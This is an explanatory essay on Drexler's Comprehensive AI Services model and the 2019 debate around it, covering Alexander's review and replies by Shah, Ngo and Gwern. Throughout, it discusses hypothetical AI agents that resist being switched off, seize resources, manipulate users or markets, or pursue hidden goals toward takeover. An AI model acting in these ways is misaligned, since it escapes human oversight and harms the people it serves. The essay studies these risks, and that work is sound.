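# Scott Alexander's 2019 review of Reframing Superintelligence, and how Drexler's AI services model has aged

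## What Drexler meant by AI services

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of how artificial intelligence could surpass people at every task without any single machine acting as a mind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. In his model, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of specialized systems, some of which build new ones. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reviewed the report on 27 August 2019. He found the idea persuasive, but raised doubts about whether intelligence can be separated from agency (the planned pursuit of goals in the world) and reached no verdict.

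Drexler was responding to a scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the institute's director. In that scenario, one AI system comes to outperform people at nearly everything while it pursues an open-ended goal, which could be as arbitrary as making paperclips. The scenario depends on two theses that Bostrom had defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Under the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system need not have humane aims. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unaltered and gaining resources, because these help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maker of this kind would have reason to resist anyone who tried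 to switch it off and to take materials that people need.

Drexler was a senior research fellow at the institute, with an office across the hall from Bostrom's. His report began as a series of Google Docs that he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to arguments among AI safety researchers. It still reads like a series of documents, with forty numbered, loosely connected sections, most of them headed by their main claim.

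Drexler was already well known for his work on nanotechnology. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that build products atom by atom. It also described a worst case, later notorious as "grey goo", in which self-copying machines run out of control. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called that scenario an obsolete distraction. He argued that a desktop factory with nanoscale parts, about as mobile as a printer, would do the same manufacturing more simply, so nobody had an incentive to build a runaway replicator, which would be hard to engineer. He wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology.

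The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, saw a clear parallel in which services correspond to the factory and a self-improving superintelligence corresponds to the replicator. The moral also carries over, since Drexler's preface shifts attention from what AI systems might choose to do to what humans might choose to do with them. The parallel explains where the argument's structure came from, but it isn't evidence for the argument, because neither the factories nor the replicators existed to test the claim about incentives.

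### A service and its three bounds

Drexler takes the word "service" from software engineering. In section 3.2 it means a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. An autonomous system that acts only for its own ends provides no service. Section II.7 adds that services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, turned that phrase into the usual definition, in which an AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

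A task has bounded results when it ends in a finished product and developers score the system on that product alone. Drexler's example in section 19.4 is Google's translation software, which has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Effects elsewhere or in later years add nothing to its score, so training does not favour them.

The bound on resources covers computing power, memory and information. Developers can penalise a system for using any of these during training, and Drexler notes in section 8.5 that they can set the penalties to shape the system instead of matching market prices. Optimisation then strips out abilities that do not help with the task, much as the designers of a racing car leave out the passenger seats. Drexler writes that components optimised in this way "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He argues that harder optimisation for a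 bounded task therefore makes a system narrower, contrary to the common assumption that it makes a system more dangerous.

Bounded time means the job ends. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent with goals for the future, and a system with nothing to achieve after its current job has no such reason to keep itself running. In section 2, Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn as they act, but developers can train an AI system, freeze it and release copies that do not change with use.

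Drexler's main example is translation, because it applies broad knowledge to a narrow task. A superhuman translator would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and history and psychology to translate a novel, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. Section 21 offers early evidence from 2016, when Google researchers trained a single network on twelve language pairs. It had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), no more than the network for a single pair, and it performed nearly as well as the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever the language, so the network had acquired something like a common representation of meaning, though it still only translated. Translation is a favourable case, however, because the output is only text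 and the job ends once the text is produced. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

A service can also be an agent. Drexler counts self-driving cars, which plan and act, as services. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that many of the services people want are agents with bounded tasks and goals. He contrasts them with a unified "AGI agent" (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence"), a single system that applies all its abilities to open-ended, long-term goals.

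### Why the collection is comprehensive

In section 3.3, Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a set of narrow systems, such as one that translates and another that designs bridges, can be generally intelligent if it can also develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants software for a job that no existing service does. Development services would interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test a candidate, and monitor it in use. They might train a new system or, as Shah notes, combine several old ones. The development services themselves need not change in the process.

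Making a new service is itself a service, so the collection can extend to any task. Development services also build one another, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite". Users might never notice the separate services, because another service can coordinate them behind a single interface.

In Section 13.3, Drexler equates the "C" in CAIS with the "G" in AGI. He writes that anyone who names a task beyond the reach of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unfeasible or incoherent. Generality is part of the definition, so a critic has to ask whether services that build other services can achieve it, rather than look for a task with no service. Drexler calls the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, a word he admitted in 2018 to abusing, by which he meant that their scope and skill keep growing rather than becoming complete all at once.

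### The model in five premises

The report never lays the whole argument out as one chain. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. AI comes from research and development. New systems emerge from many loosely connected technical jobs, and section 1.4 lists the development of training algorithms, the writing of benchmarks, the search for network designs and the design of chips. None of these jobs calls for competence at everything. Drexler thinks forecasts should start from this process, which anyone can observe, and not from an abstract model of a rational mind.

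2. Developers can automate those jobs one by one. Section I.3 gives the reasoning as a syllogism. Advances in AI will allow the step-by-step automation of all human tasks; the jobs in AI research that people still do are human tasks; so advances in AI will allow the automation of those jobs too. The opening clause carries the weight, and Drexler offers it as a hypothesis. His examples from 2017 are modest: programs that found better network designs and better training algorithms, within a range of options that people had defined. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

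3. Recursive improvement therefore needs no self-modifying agent. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers mostly pictured one system rewriting itself. In section 10.5 Drexler spreads the loop across a whole field. Research services produce better algorithms and components, developers build these into the next research services, and at no point does any system have to alter itself. Agents may come out of this process as products, but the process does not need them as parts. Nor does he expect it to be slow. Section 1.5 allows for a pace with no obvious limit, and section 24 argues that basic research could run fast with little human involvement, because its results do not act on the world until someone builds an application.

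4. Bounded tasks give a system no reason to adopt long-term instrumental goals. Here Drexler turns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to his own use: if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then superhuman intelligence can serve a goal that ends this afternoon. Seizing resources or guarding against shutdown would only slow the job down. All the bounds have to hold, though. Section 19.3 recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, that converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Chess is as narrow a subject as translation, and what makes the example alarming is the missing limit on resources. Shah adds a further qualification, that a service may still pursue an instrumental goal if it pays off before the deadline.

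5. A system made of rational agents need not behave as one rational agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for each possible outcome. Section 6.4 observes how little this demands: an agent that does nothing satisfies the conditions, and so does one that acts only once. The theorem also applies to one agent at a time. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory has many cases in which rational players end up with a result that all of them would gladly exchange for another. A client can exploit this by having one service propose a plan and a rival service attack it. Section 20 adds that collusion becomes harder as the systems grow more numerous and more varied, and when they keep no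 memory from one job to the next.

The last premise is the least reassuring. Drexler says people in AI safety widely assumed that a collection of capable services must amount to a single agent. The premise refutes that assumption, but it does not show that such a collection is unlikely to act like one. In Section 6.9, Drexler concedes that someone could combine services into a full unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour could also arise by accident.

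### Forecast and recommendation

Drexler says in section 4 that the model both describes and prescribes. As a forecast, it extends a pattern he saw in the late 2010s, when companies sold translation, image recognition and search as separate products and automated a growing share of their own research. He expected this pattern to continue up to superhuman ability with no sudden break, and to get there before anyone built a unified agent of comparable power. He still wrote in section 12.10 that, given how many people want to build a unified agent, it will probably happen "unless actively prevented", though he thought such an agent would add nothing of value to what services already provide.

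Drexler recommended that developers deliberately keep to this pattern. Separate services leave room for competition, outside criticism and testing, and he hoped that guidelines could make these practices standard. He thought it fortunate that his forecast and his recommendation agreed, because developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that does not slow them down.

The agreement between the forecast and the advice also makes the model harder to judge. If companies turned to open-ended agents, the forecast would be wrong, but the advice might become more urgent. However, Drexler's case for the advice rests partly on the claim that companies would give up little by following it, which would no longer be true if the market rewarded unified agents.

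### The risks Drexler listed

Drexler discusses misuse in Section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Services can be used for good or harmful purposes, and people already use AI to do deliberate harm. Better services would give them more power to do it, but would also help with detection and defence. Services can also cause harm without malice, because a service that suits its client may threaten someone else's job, privacy, business or military security. Drexler notes that both sides of such a conflict can have legitimate interests.

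Drexler also worried about services that people welcome but that harm them, such as addictive games and messages tuned for appeal without regard to truth. Section 7.7 mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with users and keep conversations going as long as possible. XiaoIce fits the definition of a service well enough, but the goal its developers had chosen troubled him.

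Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, complained in a comment under Shah's summary that Drexler had given only three short paragraphs, out of hundreds of pages, to the ways AI could make human failings worse. He also objected that asking what people might choose to do with AI frames the danger as misuse. He wanted to know how to design the combination of people and machines so that the total risk is as low as possible.

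The remaining dangers involve agents like the one Bostrom described. Services able to build any software could build a dangerous unified agent, and Drexler conceded in section 14.4 that such an agent could threaten humanity's existence. Agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally from services that interact closely. Drexler saw "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and he asked for studies of when a group of services starts to behave like an agent.

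Someone might also remove the bounds. In section 18.9, Drexler imagines a system trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to a score for its results. Its owner gives it full access to the internet, including other AI services, and scores it on the money that flows into certain accounts. Such a system could bet that share prices will fall and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Drexler calls the example "unpleasantly realistic", and he writes in section 14.8 that such money-maximisers pose particularly difficult problems.

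## Alexander's review: can intelligence be separated from agency?

Alexander liked the report. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he summarizes Drexler's proposal as a question: what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better? Like Drexler, he uses translation as his main example, arguing that a superintelligent Google Translate wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to translate better than it already did. He also compares AI with physical technology. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as three machines, and he expects them to separate writing, inventing and planning in the same way. A commenter called alexmennen replied that people had since combined the three machines.

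Alexander wrote that Drexler's ideas now seemed like common sense, and it worried him that none of them had occurred to him when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. But three things still confused him, and a couple of people who read the post before he published it told him they still expected agents. He did not reach much of a conclusion either way.

### The tool AI debate

Alexander had asked readers whether anyone had made the argument before. He concluded from their answers that Drexler's thesis was more or less a combination of two older ideas.

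One was the economist Robin Hanson's view that the future would contain many AI systems instead of a single dominant one. Hanson defended it against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, in a 2008 debate that the two later published as a book. In the opening essay, Hanson describes companies whose tools help to improve other tools, in chains that can loop back on themselves, much as Drexler's development services build one another. But Alexander said in the comments that, as far as he could see, Hanson had not claimed these systems wouldn't be agents. Another reader quoted the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wrote in 2011 that specialized machines would soundly beat any general intelligence in the marketplace.

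The other idea was tool AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The point had its own thread on the forum *LessWrong*, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. In his general definition, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool only explains it to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and so could always choose to build the tool.

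Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that this description leaves out the hard parts. A planner can't check every possible action, so it needs clever ways to search. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in twenty. A machine that planned better than people would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code, so it would be formidable even if it only gave advice.

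Alexander also worried about the explaining step, because programmers have to give the machine some standard for a good explanation. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies, accurately, that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The system has succeeded by its programmed standard, because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

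Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval, because getting it is usually more trouble than it is worth. The rest of *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* defends his institute. He argued that a planning tool would require the same safety specialists as an agent, and that researchers had proposed so many "obvious" solutions to AI risk that nobody should blame the institute for passing over this one.

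Said Achmiz, a regular reader, told Alexander that any discussion of the subject had to deal with this literature. Drexler deals with part of it in section 25, where he distinguishes two ways of scoring an adviser. An adviser rewarded for how things turn out gains by manipulating the client's decision, while one rewarded for describing what would follow from each option gains nothing by steering the client. The second method would rule out the answer that drove the patient to despair, if developers keep to it, but Drexler admits that competition may still favour messages with a perverse appeal.

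Much of the older debate doesn't apply to Drexler's model, though. Karnofsky's tool AI never acts, but Drexler's services can, as a self-driving car does, if their tasks are bounded. Yudkowsky's fuel controllers are therefore as much evidence for Drexler's view as against it. Alexander overlooks this difference between tools and services when he writes that services would just sit around turning inputs into outputs.

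### Broad knowledge without agency

Alexander doubts that a narrow service could do tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People would fall back on common sense, which he suspects comes from knowing something about thousands of subjects, from gardening to ballistics. According to Alexander, Drexler accepts that such work may need new kinds of AI that have fairly complete models of the world, reason across many fields and learn as they go, but denies that these need to be agents. Alexander leaves open whether Drexler is right.

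Drexler argues the point in section 6.5 by treating broad knowledge as a set of predictions. One model predicts the outcome of a proposed action in a given situation, and another predicts how much people would approve of that outcome. More knowledge makes both models more accurate without giving either one a goal. A self-driving car could use them every time it steers and still have no goal beyond reaching the destination its passenger chose.

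A commenter who had not read Drexler's arguments made the same point about translation, calling the task "stateless" because the system carries nothing over from one request to the next. Nuclear defence is harder to treat as stateless. A service could draft the plan in one go, but once an attack began, each move would change the next. Drexler expects leaders to hand fast tactical decisions to machines and keep strategic ones for themselves, since strategy allows time to judge advice. But in a nuclear attack, leaders might have only minutes to make the largest strategic decision.

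One reader objected that the important distinction was between general and narrow systems, and that a sufficiently general one would be dangerous whether or not it was an agent. Alexander disagreed, replying that the paperclip maker is a specialist and is dangerous because it pursues a goal. He suggested that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced earlier that year, was rather like a generalist service. It had a little knowledge of every subject and could produce a text on weapon design, but it would never start making weapons. He thought the useful question was whether services can become agents, not whether specialists can become generalists.

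A commenter called Briefling described how easily someone might turn an AI service into an agent. An AI with superhuman skill at a task such as running presidential campaigns should be able to answer any question about its field, including questions about itself. Its owner could then keep asking how it would behave if it were trying to take over the world, and do whatever it answered. Another reader, rho, doubted the first step, because a system can be excellent at a task without being able to put what it knows into words. If Briefling is right, though, someone could turn a capable enough adviser into an agent by writing a short program, and the adviser's safety depends on nobody doing so.

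Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought a system could do harm even if nobody turned it into an agent. He imagined one trained like GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, with no agency and no ability to improve itself. He concluded that if such a system had enough knowledge, side effects of its training would sometimes lead it to produce manipulative text instead of honest predictions.

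Another Slate Star Codex reader gave a simple example of how a model that only makes predictions can still change the world. A climate model forecasts ten degrees of warming, people take countermeasures, and the forecast turns out wrong. The next time, the model accounts for the countermeasures and forecasts five degrees. People prepare for five, which prevents half of the ten degrees that were coming, and the forecast comes true. The second forecast is more accurate than the first but leaves everyone worse off.

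A third reader blamed the operators, who had never settled whether the forecast should include people's response to it. David Krueger, who was researching the problem for his doctorate, said that developers have more control than such stories suggest, because they can build systems that have no goal of influencing the world, for instance by making them short-sighted. He considered unplanned agency an extremely important possibility, but only a possibility. Byrnes was less confident that anyone knew how to build such systems. He wrote that building a system like the one Drexler describes, and using it safely, would be at least 95 per cent of the solution to technical AI safety, which implies that Drexler described the goal but left most of the work still to be done.

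### Are agents easier to train?

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, improved by playing against itself. Alexander wondered whether developers might train a broad reasoner similarly, by letting it practise in a simulated world. This would resemble human evolution and might produce similar drives. If agents were easier to "evolve" than services, they could arrive first, either because their designers saw nothing wrong with them or because nobody recognised them as agents.

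Alexander reports no answer from Drexler on this point, although section 7 of the report is about it. Drexler concedes there that general learning ability plausibly depends on human-like experience, since people are the only known example of it, and he notes that researchers had already built simulated agents with forms of curiosity and imagination. But he argues that human-like skills don't bring human-like life goals with them. Even if the training did produce opaque and troublesome agents, he says, developers could use their abilities to make compact systems that can learn but lack the dangerous goals. This assumes that developers already have such an agent under control, so it doesn't address Alexander's worry that the agent might come first and go unrecognised.

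Commenters disagreed about the comparison with evolution. Baby Beluga pointed out that evolution optimised people to reproduce, yet people invented condoms. A translation program optimised only to translate might likewise end up pursuing some other goal. Others replied that even the simplest organisms evolved to survive among rivals, while Google Translate is not required to do so. Eli thought services would be easier to train than agents. An agent has to estimate the value of long sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, while a service can treat each case separately.

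Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, sided with Bostrom. He thought the report contained no major new ideas but made the best available case for the tool side, and he still considered agents more likely and more dangerous. Yudkowsky has not changed his mind either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

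The best evidence in the thread concerned YouTube's recommendation system, which one reader had offered as an example of a service that was already changing the world without being an agent. Gwern replied that it was a reinforcement-learning system. Google had moved from predicting which video a person would watch next to a method called REINFORCE, which trained the system to increase viewing over time. According to a *New York Times* article he quoted, the change raised views across the site by nearly 1 per cent and was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. One of the system's developers said it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos.

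A commenter called Reasoner answered that such cases were rare. Reasoner noted that a search for reinforcement-learning jobs returned about 1 per cent as many results as a search for machine-learning jobs, and said much of the interest in the method was hype. Gwern countered that companies don't publish their trade secrets. The job count does show that few firms used the method in 2019, but Gwern's claim was about the direction in which competition pushes firms, and one of the largest websites in the world had moved that way and profited. Reasoner made a stronger argument about the consequences of using such methods. Google also used machine learning to control the cooling of its data centres, and nothing would lead such a controller to protect its off switch if the switch was never part of its training.

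A reader called 4bpp suggested that a tool differs from an agent only in the length of time over which the system learns. If Google Maps tried unusual routes and scored them by journey time, it might learn from enough years of data that traffic jams around City Hall lead to more road funding and so to shorter journeys a decade later. It would then start causing jams, which many people would call meddling in politics. Drexler's bound on time rules this out, because nobody would score a route by journeys ten years later. However, YouTube's engineers had loosened that bound slightly when they began to count later viewing as well as the next click, because this worked better.

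### Choosing what to look at

People choose where to look, which books to read and whose advice to seek. Alexander thought AI had so far solved even very difficult problems without making such agent-like choices, and he asked whether that could last. Two Slate Star Codex commenters mentioned systems that perhaps already made them. AlphaGo's search selects which moves to examine more closely. One version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had to move a camera around the map and so had to plan where to look.

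Gwern had made this the centre of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that he has continued to revise. He argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful, and he finds actions at every level of machine learning:

- Within a single computation, a network can use "attention" to concentrate on the informative parts of an input, and can learn how long to keep working on a hard one.
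- During training, it can choose its examples. A classifier that has seen ninety-nine photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more cats, and it will learn faster if it can ask for them.
- Before training, another program can choose the design of the network.
- In the world, a system can try things and learn from the results. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human games, and became superhuman only when it played its own.

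A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line that separates two classes, to within an error of ε. With random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining stretch of line every time, so it needs only about log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand.

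Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose not to act and only give answers, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it will do better wherever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when action helps. It also compares only performance, so someone who accepts it could still prefer the tool because it is safer.

Reasoner objected that choosing examples is not the same as reinforcement learning, and that a small agent-like part inside a system doesn't make the whole system an agent. He thought Gwern was describing something more like a group of services improving one another. Work that both Drexler and Gwern cite supports him. In 2017, Barret Zoph and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern counts each design choice as an action, while Drexler treats the whole search as a service that ends when it delivers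 a network. Gwern's examples show that systems which choose what to attend to will outperform those that don't. But Drexler can accept nearly all of these examples, because they don't show that such choices add up to a goal that outlasts the job.

### The paperclip maker and the pressure to build agents

Alexander imagines a paperclip maker built with 2019 technology. It would take in gigabytes of data about past attempts to get paperclips and work out better than any person why some succeeded. It couldn't go far beyond those attempts to a completely new strategy or move itself to better hardware. It would give its plans to a human, who would review them and make paperclips 10 per cent more effectively. Alexander infers that, because this system is so much weaker than Bostrom's agent, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent. He adds that Drexler disagrees and that he himself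 doesn't understand why.

Several people had given reasons to expect such pressure. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Drexler's institute, imagines asking a tool for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes an economic argument that waiting for people limits how fast a system can work. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time that a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can therefore at most double its speed. People can also introduce errors. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the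 mouse, increasingly decided games. These are reasons to let software act, which Drexler's model already permits. A Slate Star Codex reader called pontifex raised a more direct problem for the model. Programs for classifying images and for handling text already shared much the same design, so progress on harmless services would also help anyone trying to build an agent.

Drexler did explain why he expected little pressure, but his explanation rests on a part of his model that Alexander got wrong. Alexander wrote that services would not self-improve, that human researchers would still have to turn their insights into anything new, and that automating every part of AI research would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. No single service has to rewrite itself in Drexler's model, but automating AI research is central to it, and he calls such automation the most direct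 path to an intelligence explosion. The commenter rho came closer to Drexler's model than the review did. He singled out the service that develops other services as the one thing that would benefit from recursive improvement, and said that if DeepMind could automate itself, nobody would be steering any more.

The mistake makes the services model look weaker than it is. Alexander compares Bostrom's agent with a single fixed service that can't go beyond its training data. In Drexler's version, the factory owner would return for a better system to the development services, which would also be improving. That is why Drexler calls the incentive to build a self-improving agent "remarkably small". This is the explanation Alexander was missing, though Drexler may be too optimistic, and Shah and Ngo both questioned the argument.

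The mistake also makes the model look safer. If every advance has to wait for human researchers, services have time to spread before anyone builds a dangerous agent, and Alexander hopes these services will then help detect and contain it. A reader called moridinamael thought they would only delay such an agent, since a general agent would find a way around any set of specialized defences. Another, gbdub, replied that a general system needn't beat a specialist at its own job, just as it needn't beat AlphaGo at Go. Both argued about skill, but the outcome also depends on how much time the defenders have. Drexler warned that automated research could bring ordinary AI risks, and perhaps extreme ones, sooner than people expected.

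## Would unified agents outperform services? Shah, Ngo and Drexler

Alexander wrote that he did not understand why Drexler saw so little pressure to build unified agents. Two AI safety researchers, Shah and Ngo, had publicly addressed that question seven months earlier, though his review mentions neither. Shah published a summary of the report on 8 January 2019, and Ngo published comments on it on 12 January. Both had discussed the ideas with Drexler, and both thought he underestimated what a unified agent could do.

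### Drexler's case for services

In section 12, Drexler considers two arguments that unified agents are unavoidable. One is that AI able to improve itself will almost inevitably become an agent. His account of automated research is meant to answer this, and section 11 adds that, in the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at building AI before it can model the world well enough to seize control of it. Its developers would therefore have a powerful tool for AI research while it was still fairly safe. Drexler sees no compelling reason for them to seal that tool in an opaque box and leave it to work on itself.

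The other reason is that an agent would be too valuable to resist. Drexler replies that people want AI for particular jobs, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent, and no single job needs every ability. He grants that curiosity and old ambitions will draw some people to open-ended agents, but says that military and economic competition, which are stronger motives, don't require them. The dispute then depends on which kind of system does the jobs better.

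Drexler's main argument, in section 38, is the division of labour. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These bodies of knowledge barely overlap, so different people can learn and apply them in parallel, and whoever coordinates them needs to know only a little of each. He expects the same of AI, and cites a 2017 translation system by Noam Shazeer and colleagues in which a managing component passes each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks chosen from thousands. The experts were not assigned subjects but came to specialize during training, each in some obscure point of grammar or meaning. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity.

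Optimisation should also favour specialised services, since it strips out abilities a task doesn't need. Drexler also thinks that unified agents only look simple. An agent that improves itself must contain the equivalent of a whole automated research field, and an agent that can do anything must contain the equivalent of every service, plus a way to coordinate them. Putting all of this into one system hides the parts without reducing the work, and makes them harder to test separately.

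In section 17, Drexler considers the most obvious threat to this argument, end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once on the final result instead of assembling it from separately designed parts. He calls its results in games and robot movement startling, but doubts that it would work for everything. He asks what inputs and what score would suit a system that has to make witty conversation, drive a car and do AI research. Researchers at the time were struggling to transfer skills even between similar games. A system trained only on roads would also seldom see a child chase a ball, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds.

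Drexler says it would count against his view if end-to-end training of a single black box proved both cheap and good across a very wide range of abilities, because advanced AI might then lack the separate, testable parts that his safety proposals use.

### Shah's reply: integration wins in the end

Shah thought deep learning had already shown that end-to-end training works better wherever it is possible. It had proved better in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, so he agreed that services would come first. But he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He thought integrated systems would replace modular ones task by task as computing power, data and model size grew.

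This reply answers the argument about complexity. Drexler is right that a capable system must perform many functions, but that does not mean engineers should decide where one function ends and the next begins. His own translation example fits Shah's view at least as well, since the experts were parts of a single system and no engineer decided how to divide the work among them.

Drexler answered by email, and Shah posted extracts with his permission. Drexler wrote that the belief that unified agents are more flexible and efficient came from "an illusion of simplicity", and referred Shah to section 13. He added that a system's ability to plan far ahead and draw on wide knowledge would simply be useful as long as its task was bounded. Shah agreed that agents hide their workings and that optimisation in current machine learning is strongly focused on its task, but he still expected integrated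 systems to perform better.

The exchange led Shah to divide the disagreement into two questions. The first is whether advanced systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. The second is whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals, as Bostrom's agent does. Shah and Drexler disagreed about the first, but Shah was unsure how far they disagreed about the second. He thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems that were still specialized for bounded tasks and did not search broadly for long-term plans. He did worry about "inner optimizers", trained systems that run their own search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended.

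The division is useful because Drexler could be wrong on the first question and still be right on the second. Google's translation network, for instance, was opaque but still bounded. If all AI were like that, much of his engineering advice would no longer apply, but his central claim, that great intelligence can serve small goals, would still hold.

A commenter called jvmncs doubted that anyone had to choose between modular and integrated systems. In the commenter's example, a keyboard's auto-correction, several text classifiers and a translator all use one language service and send their errors back to improve it, so the parts stay distinct but are trained together. Shah broadly agreed, and said the main drawback would be that the language service would adapt to its users in ways that people found increasingly hard to understand. Another reader, lemonhope, proposed testing whether tasks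 overlap at all by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

In a later comment, Shah wrote that he had read the report three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it, and that he trusted his earlier summary more than his present memory. He pointed to two opinions of his own in that summary. One was the point about end-to-end training. In the other, he objected to Drexler taking comfort in the separation between learning and competence, because safety researchers mostly worry about systems that keep learning or planning while in use, and even a frozen system might do that if it had access to an external memory.

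### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. He suggested that an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that Drexler's model would hold much beyond that stage. He argued that services become harder to make safe individually as they become more powerful, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

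Ngo's first example for the claim about weak services was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, was influenced by everything else he knew, and changed as he wrote. He could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. Ngo allowed that a good system might have modules, but argued that people could not specify them, or even understand them, without falling behind developers who let training find its own structure. He also pointed out that each lobe of the human brain would count as a "service" if the word could mean any part that does useful computation.

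Shah agreed that the answer depended on whether tasks can be decomposed. He was more hopeful than Ngo that they can, partly because of research on splitting hard questions into pieces small enough for a limited system to answer. Under his own summary, he suggested that even policing, which seems to need an agent, might break down into subtasks that don't. Such decomposition was still a research hypothesis in 2019, and Shah had no demonstration that it worked.

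Ngo next argued that people use the same mental faculties for nearly everything they do. If many services need similar faculties, merging them may be more efficient, especially if the merged system can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Drexler partly answers this in section 39, where he pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. When a task falls into a gap, a system that has learned how to learn can make a new tile, though the first use takes some extra time and data. This accounts for fast learning, but does not show that many tiles are more efficient than one large one. Shah agreed with Ngo and expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

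Ngo and Shah also disagreed about which precedents to rely on. Ngo noted that the only known general intelligence, humanity, consists of agents with open-ended goals. Shah preferred to look at how earlier technologies had developed. Ngo replied that none of those technologies had been a distributed system able to do every human task. Neither had a way to settle which precedent mattered more, though Shah accepted that human evolution deserved some weight.

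The claim about powerful services depends mainly on what Ngo called an overseer, the service that chooses and combines the others. To carry out an arbitrary large task, it would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and enough time to complete complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Shah answered that a service can have broad understanding, citing translation as an example, and that people could monitor which services an overseer called on and limit the information it received. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous. The overseer might itself consist of bounded services, but it would again be unclear whether such a design could compete.

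Ngo also pressed Shah on the word "bounded", asking whether a service that discovered a way to seize extra resources for its task would do so. Shah said it would, but he hoped that no service could seize and use a great deal before its time ran out. On this reading, a service is bounded mainly by its time limit, and developers would have the most reason to relax that limit for Ngo's overseer.

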